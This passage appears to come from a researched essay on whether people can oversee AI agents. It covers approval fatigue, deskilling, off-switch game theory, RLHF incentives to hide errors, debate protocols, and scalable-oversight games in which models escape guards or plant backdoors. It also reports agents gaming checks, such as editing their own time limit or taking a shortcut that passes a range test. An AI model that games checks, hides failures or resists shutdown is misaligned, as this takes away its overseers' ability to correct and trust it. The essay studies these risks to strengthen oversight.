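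In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Adding a second person to advise the reviewer may therefore help little unless the reviewer forms her own opinion before seeing the advice.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a different problem from an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They each chose one applicant from every pair in a set of 12. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. About a third of the professionals worked alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored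 gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Those working alone slightly favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men, and its advice also made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

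These overseers often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The overseers still let discrimination through because they were no more likely to reject advice when it came from the discriminatory system.

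Money may explain part of this. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI. Overruling the generic AI to be fairer could therefore lose them money. In interviews, professionals also put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

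### Approving out of habit

Approval fatigue develops when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in 1,000 was harmful. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness, because the testers should have rejected every command.

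Users also find ways to stop the requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore get less oversight than one that asks rarely.

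People pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. This suggests that they read the plan before answering, perhaps because it comes once and concerns a choice they care about. The rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because many who reject a plan probably just want something done differently.

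### Losing the skill to check

Some of the most direct evidence on deskilling, which means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Researchers at four Polish centres studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after.

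If AI caused the fall, the doctors would be missing adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody randomly assigned patients or periods, so seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain the result. For example, if doctors preferred to use AI on high-risk patients, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

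A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
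| Inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors improved with AI but returned to about their original level without it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. Its margins of error allow for a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish doctors had also just begun to use AI in their routine work, whereas the final phase of the Norwegian trial came after AI was removed. Doctors who sometimes have AI may be less alert without it than doctors who know it is gone.

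People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested 52 programmers on a task with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The experiment covered one short task, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

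### How people oversee agents

There is much more to check in an agent's work than in a scan or a loan application, and experienced users do not try to approve all of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instructions), compared with 5 percent for new users.

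Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. On that reading, experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. A similar pattern appears in other companies' software that uses Anthropic's programming interface, where people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

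This interpretation is reasonable, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some cases the user had enough help to carry on alone. Nobody counted the mistakes users missed, so the figures cannot show whether experienced users catch a larger share.

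Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This can spare users from watching constantly, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions and is confident in its reading will not ask.

#### Auditing, monitoring and steering

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) identify three ways of overseeing agents. People can audit the work afterwards, monitor it as it happens, or steer the agent by setting instructions and limits in advance. Much of their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory testing agents on ordinary research tasks.

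One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it treated one fly as representative of them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer would have passed a test that checked only whether it fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by auditing how the agent had reached the answer.

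Such audits take a lot of work. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents had to find the two American presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. To answer this simple question, they exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may leave out what it did.

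Live monitoring can prevent harm that an audit would find too late, but the person has to recognise a problem while the agent moves on to other steps. The biologists were selective about what they read. For a task about how flies walk, one of them first checked a graph to see whether the left and right legs moved alternately, as they should. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. This check took seconds and relied on knowledge of flies rather than on the agent's account.

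A reviewer looking at the same graph could miss a subtler mistake. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible. A quick check is useful when it targets a known weakness, but passing it is weak evidence that there are no other errors.

Steering avoids some of these problems by preventing mistakes. A user can limit which files an agent opens and how much it spends, and can set when it must ask first. But instructions alone may not be enough. During tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research, some experiments exceeded their time limit. The system tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit is much safer if the agent has no permission to edit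 it.

Detailed instructions also take time to write. The biologists debated whether to give agents only the data and the goal or also explain most of the method. An agent may choose a bad method if it gets too little guidance, but a scientist who gives too much has already done the hard part. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with minimal ones but cost more to run.

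Passi and Singh conclude that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. Those failures show that agents' work needs checking, but not that people can check it or that an automated check could not do it better. Their laboratory cases explain how errors get past people, but not how often. Passi and Singh are more persuasive when they argue that developers and employers should share the work of making oversight possible, because users cannot check what an agent's developers hide or what their employers give them no time to examine.

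#### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) update Bainbridge's argument and make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, follow a changing plan and foresee harm, all at once. The more work she delegates, the less practice she gets at the thinking these tasks require.

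They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success even when she hasn't read the plan. In the billing job, the agent might learn that short, confident summaries get approved sooner than summaries that list every doubt. As it got better at winning approval, its users would notice less. This is a hypothesis, though it fits other evidence that people prefer models that flatter them.

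One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The growing number of interruptions by experienced users is consistent with this. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise in time. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change.

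Their slogan combines two effects that need different remedies. There is fairly good evidence that people check less carefully as a session goes on, and a break may restore their attention. Permanent loss of skill would be more serious, but most of the evidence for it concerns people who use AI to do their work, and the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict. Nobody has yet shown that reviewing agents makes programmers worse at it from year to year.

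### How many harmful actions get through

Even a fairly good reviewer misses many errors when the volume is high. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 365 harmful actions a year. A reviewer who checks every action and catches 60 percent of the harmful ones would miss about 146 a year.

With *N* actions, a harmful share *h* and *k* reviewers who each catch a share *c*, the number missed is

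*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*)^*k*.

A second reviewer who also catches 60 percent reduces the 146 to about 58 if the two reviewers' misses are independent. The table also includes the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, which used obviously dangerous commands, so those rates may not apply to a real company.

| Who checks every action | Harmful actions caught | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 percent | 146 |
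| Two fully independent reviewers | 84 percent | 58 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6 percent | 315 |
| The testers after 50 or more requests | 5 percent | 347 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89 percent | 40 |

Misses by different reviewers are seldom independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that the automated check also caught. Adding the testers to the automated check would therefore have reduced the misses in the table only from 40 to 38 a year.

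Two colleagues who read the same agent-written summary may miss even more of the same harmful actions. If the second reviewer catches only 20 percent of what the first one missed, about 117 harmful actions a year get through, twice as many as with independent reviewers. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than hiring a third reviewer.

Time sets another limit. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can manage fewer than 100 of the day's 1,000 actions.

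### What random checks can establish

A company that cannot check every action carefully can check a random sample to estimate what share is harmful. If that share is *p*, the probability of finding no harmful actions in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 percent for *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000. So if the company checks 3,000 random actions and finds none harmful, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful.

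That assumes the checkers notice every harmful action in the sample. If they notice only 60 percent, the company needs about 5,000 checks that find nothing harmful. If they do as badly as Anthropic's testers, it needs about 22,000. If checkers who miss nothing find one harmful action, the company needs about 4,700 checks to support the same claim.

The result also applies only until conditions change, since a new model, a new kind of task or a change in what the agent is allowed to do could alter the error rate. At 60 careful checks a day, 3,000 checks take 50 days. A company that replaced its model every three months would therefore have this assurance less than half the time.

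Random checks are of little use against very rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one action in a million is catastrophic would require checking about three million actions and finding no catastrophes, and this company's agents take more than eight years to perform that many. It is better to deny agents permission to take actions that could be catastrophic.

Sampling can still reveal faults that people miss when they see one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used an AI system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers who later examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the system had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

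### Remedies and how well they work

#### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Anthropic's usage study estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible. If a company asked for approval only for those, a reviewer would see about eight requests a day instead of 1,000. More approvals may be needed, because some reversible actions also do harm and a language model judged which actions were irreversible. But even several times as many requests would take up little of a reviewer's day.

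An automated check can filter which requests reach a human reviewer. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of this check. The check mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the company with 1,000 actions a day would have about five blocked actions a day for a person to review. Roughly one in six of the blocked actions would be harmful, and about 62 harmful actions a year would get past the check.

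Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which to use, so part of the difference may come from the people or their tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

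#### Evidence that does not come from the agent

A reviewer is harder to mislead if she looks at what the agent did before she reads its account. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. When its developers included the explanations and the results of the actions, the check became less accurate. The developers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame what it did. In the billing job, the programmer could compare the number of records in the old and new databases before opening the five o'clock summary.

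Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. People who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received a suggestion with an explanation. They still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they disliked the designs that helped most. Deciding first is more practical for a diagnosis than for a day of an AI agent's programming, because the reviewer would have to write the whole program first.

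#### Planted errors

Employers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting harmless ones. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain.

About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points. At five a day, that takes 20 working days. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. But reviewers may learn to recognise them, and if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Anthropic's experiment and airports' use of the method show that planting errors can measure attention, but nobody has tested whether it improves the oversight of agents over months.

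#### Rest and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts and regular work without AI. They would bar people from approving work if they benefit from its approval, and would stop rewarding reviewers for speed. These are sensible responses to fatigue, deskilling and bad incentives, but no trials yet show how much they help people who oversee agents.

One of their new proposals is to track whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking questions may have stopped reviewing. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees. Reviewers who know about the tracking could also ask pointless questions to improve their record.

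One day a month of practice without AI takes up about 5 percent of a full-time employee's working days, and she will probably get less done on that day. The practice helps only if the AI system fails and she notices or has to take over, so an employer with a reliable system will be tempted to cancel it. Bainbridge thought operators would need practice most when the system was reliable.

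## Whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves

Rest, practice and better evidence help a reviewer who could recognise a mistake if she looked carefully enough. When an AI system knows much more than she does, she may look carefully and still be unable to tell whether its work is right. She then needs the system to accept correction even when she might be wrong, and she needs help judging its work.

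### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would accept being stopped. In the paper's model, the machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

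Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. If the machine acts at once, the average value to her is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

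People do make mistakes. If she blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*,

which beats switching off only while *e* is below about 43 percent. The table shows how this limit falls as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
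|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | −2 | 6 | 43 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 8 | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 percent |

At 95 percent confidence, even a person who never errs adds only one point, and one who errs a tenth of the time makes things worse. The override condition is the same as before, but now the machine does the calculation and decides whether to give the person a chance to override it. Sometimes it would be right not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

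A machine may be too confident in its own judgment to defer to a person when it should. Suppose a good action gains 10 points, a bad one loses 20, and a blocked one scores zero. The machine is 95 percent sure that each action is good, but only 60 percent are, and the person overseeing it misjudges 20 percent of them. Because it is so confident, the machine acts without her approval and loses an average of 2 points per action. If it had deferred to her, it would have gained an average of 3.2. Designers could deliberately make the machine less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much doubt makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

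The result also depends on the machine having no aim except the person's good. If its developers accidentally gave it some other fixed goal, her objection would provide no information relevant to that goal, and the machine would have no reason to wait.

The model also leaves out the burden of asking. If the time a question takes is worth more than one point to the person, a machine that is 95 percent confident should not ask even a faultless person. Frequent questions also tire people, which raises *e* and weakens the case for asking again. In the model, the person is also the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

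Microsoft's draft code avoids the calculation by requiring models to accept shutdown no matter how confident they are. This protects people from an overconfident model, but only if training produces a model that follows the rule.

#### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Even a faultless decision-maker may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues give an example in which an assistant helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

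| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The pair then averages 1 over the four cases. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an assistant that shares her goals sometimes acts without asking her, even though she reasons perfectly.

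If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer to the person without loss. But an AI agent that has worked for a day can seldom pass on everything, and its user usually gets a summary. Garber and colleagues also show that the best strategy can involve less deferring when communication is limited than when there is none. Better summaries improve the results the pair can achieve, but they do not necessarily give the person more control.

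### How obedient a machine should be

The same question arises when a person gives orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants. If the owner sometimes orders the wrong thing, the second robot can do better by learning her preferences from many orders and ignoring the occasional mistake, which means it must sometimes disobey. With enough experience and a correct model of her preferences, it would follow an order only when what she ordered was the best choice.

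That conclusion changes when the robot's model leaves out something people care about. For example, a hospital delivery robot's model might include nurses' preferences about speed and battery life but not noise. When a nurse sends it the long way round at night, the order appears to be a mistake, so the robot takes the short corridor past the sleeping patients. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

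Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot always obeys its first ten orders and records how often it would have disagreed with an order if that order were the only one it had seen. A robot that has an adequate model and uses their learning method should nearly always agree with an order judged this way. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of what robots with incomplete models had lost.

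The simulations were simple and treated preferences as weighted sums of a few features, and real people are harder to model. But the argument for obedience does not depend on people being wiser than machines. A system can be better than its owner at every calculation and still lack a fact about what she values, and it may be unable to tell that the fact is missing. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now and aim in the long run for robots that judge when to obey.

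### Judging work that one cannot fully see

People influence an AI system during training as well as while it runs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers train the system to score well on those predictions. This rewards whatever looks good to the people comparing, so if those people miss something important, training can reward the system for hiding it.

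*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while an evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose half of attempts work. A working installation is worth 10, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. An attempt that leaves error messages visible is worth 2.5 on average. Hiding them lowers this to 2, because when the installation fails, the user has broken software and no warning.

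When the log contains no message, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent, she values an empty log at −0.6, much better than an error message. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, and training favours it. Honesty would look better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure at five in six or more.

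Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training finds the behaviour that looks best to her. If that behaviour is not really the best, and the best behaviour does not look best, then the trained system must show at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, it looks better partly because people overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up real value to make people underestimate it less, as when an agent fills the log with details the user doesn't want.

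Developers can try to adjust training for what evaluators cannot see. In four small tests, training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary training found it in none. But this method requires knowing what the evaluator believes when she sees an empty log. Even then, developers cannot learn some facts from her choices. If a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, they cannot learn how much she objects to the hiding, however many comparisons she makes.

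#### The disputed experiments of 2024

The theorem describes what training rewards, but it doesn't establish how often real systems learn to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that were small for the time. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote. After training, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

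These results now look much weaker. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The critics repaired one of the three set-ups, using a newer model, and accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the software had also truncated about a third of the problems.

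The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their repair suggests that the incentive matters less when a model can do the task. When the model could not read the story, it could win approval only by sounding right. Once it could read the story, it learned to answer correctly. Greater capability therefore helps by making correct answers easier to produce. However, it also leads people to use AI systems for work that evaluators cannot judge, where evaluators reward a correct answer no more than a convincing wrong one.

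### Letting two systems argue

People might be able to judge the work of a system more capable than themselves if another capable system pointed out its faults. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum debate in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

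In one of their examples, a debater named Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. Counting them would take the judge far too long, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge never examines the other numbers, but if both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only by giving the right total.

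Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. A judge limited to fairly quick calculations could check any answer that has a short proof. By judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs, and it includes finding the best move in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real AI systems do not play perfectly.

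The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of *s* elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step against its two inputs, which takes at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. For an engineer at Anthropic, whose agents write more in a week than anyone could read in ten, this would be an enormous saving.

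Narrowing a debate to one disputed step also makes the whole outcome depend on one judgment. If the judge gets one disputed step in ten wrong, about one debate in ten could end wrongly, and a dishonest debater would try to steer towards the steps the judge finds hardest. A dispute about whether a number is prime comes down to something anyone can check, but one about whether a hospital should close a ward may end in a question on which sensible people disagree.

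#### Arguments too tangled to refute

The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, an honest debater may be unable to refute a dishonest one, who can split an easy question into many hard ones. Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows that some step must be wrong, but checking any one of them would take years. If only one step is wrong, he has a 1 percent chance of finding it by picking at random. Alice may not know which step is wrong either. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments with human debaters.

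*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she cannot find one, Bob wins. He can therefore defeat a tangled argument by doubting many of its steps a little. He needs computing power roughly comparable to Alice's.

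Some sound arguments also lose under this protocol. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps and Bob gives each one an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance. The protocol guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find an argument that would survive small changes in these probabilities, such as one that rests on many overlapping tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true claim safer than accepting a false one. But people who rely on an AI system for a discovery may be relying on the kind of delicate argument that the protocol rejects.

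The way an earlier version of the paper defined this stability caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake. The correction is a good sign for the mathematics, but it also shows how hard it is to check an argument for a safety guarantee.

Debates between AI models have helped people answer questions in experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people without the debates. But the debaters' main advantage was having read the story, which the judges could easily have understood. A debate about a discovery that no person understands would be a harder test.

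### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A capable system may also learn the right lesson from a supervisor who is often wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by training a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model closed:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

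The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4, trained on the answers of a model at the level of GPT-2, typically closed about half the gap on language tasks. It had already learned a good deal about these tasks from ordinary text, and the weaker model's answers mainly showed it which task to do.

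This gives some hope that a system could outperform its human teachers even if their lessons are imperfect. It gives less hope if the teachers make consistent mistakes because, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, a very capable system might learn to predict those too. A system might also learn less about superhuman tasks from human writing than GPT-4 learned about ordinary language tasks.

#### Success rates in four games

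In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. In four games, one model acted as a Guard and another as a "Houdini" that tried to get past it. They rated general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answers better. They also rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game, with the formula used to rate chess players.

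They also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The oversight works only if every step succeeds. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard, using the number of steps that maximizes that chance. A model 400 points ahead of another would win about 91 percent of direct votes between their answers.

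| Game | What the Houdini does | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who try to vote it out | 13.5 percent |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a working program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4 percent |

The estimate for Debate is barely above chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but a Guard that acted at random would almost never win those.

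These figures are rough extrapolations from old models, not forecasts. Researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, and in Wargames another model decided who had won. In the backdoor game, the hidden code was often obvious to people. Stronger models did better at this game only because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors fooled Guards no more often than those of weaker models. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which suggests that developers could choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

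The chance of failure also grows if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation. If each round independently fails with probability *p*, and one failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent risk per round, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 69 rounds, or 17 years if a new generation arrives every three months. With a 10 percent risk, it falls to half in under two years.

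### When AI systems do the safety research

Developers would also like AI to improve oversight methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that methods developed by AI agents at Anthropic beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers for reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in small models.

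This is real progress on safety research, and people could see that each method worked without understanding it in advance, because they could measure the failures. But a measure of deception has the same weakness as the software log. A model's score can improve because it has become more honest or because it deceives in ways that the test misses. People can guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the agents and by studying why the successful methods work. They would still need to recognise failures that nobody has measured yet, and *TASTE* found that models remain poor at predicting which safety proposals experts will prefer.

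If AI agents eventually design the training of their own successors, a subtle fault in one generation could affect the next. The agents at Anthropic worked on small models, which people can study and retrain cheaply. To check the agents' methods on a system more capable than any person, people would have to evaluate that system, which is the problem the research is meant to solve.

### Whether a person is still the overseer

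In all these schemes, AI does much of the checking, but they differ in how much they leave for a person to oversee. In a debate, a person stays close to the decision because she judges every dispute that reaches her. In nested oversight, she may check only the first model in a chain. If an automated check reviews an agent's commands, she may see only the commands it blocks.

A person who relies on a checker can reasonably claim to be the overseer if she could discover that the checker was failing and do something about it. To discover this, she needs evidence from outside the checker. Suppose an AI system reviews a million actions by another AI system and reports that all were safe. If she can judge the actions herself, she can check a random sample. If they are too difficult for her to judge, a sample does not help, but she can plant known faults and count how many the checker finds. Programmers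 check their tests in a similar way, by deliberately breaking the software to see whether the tests detect the fault.

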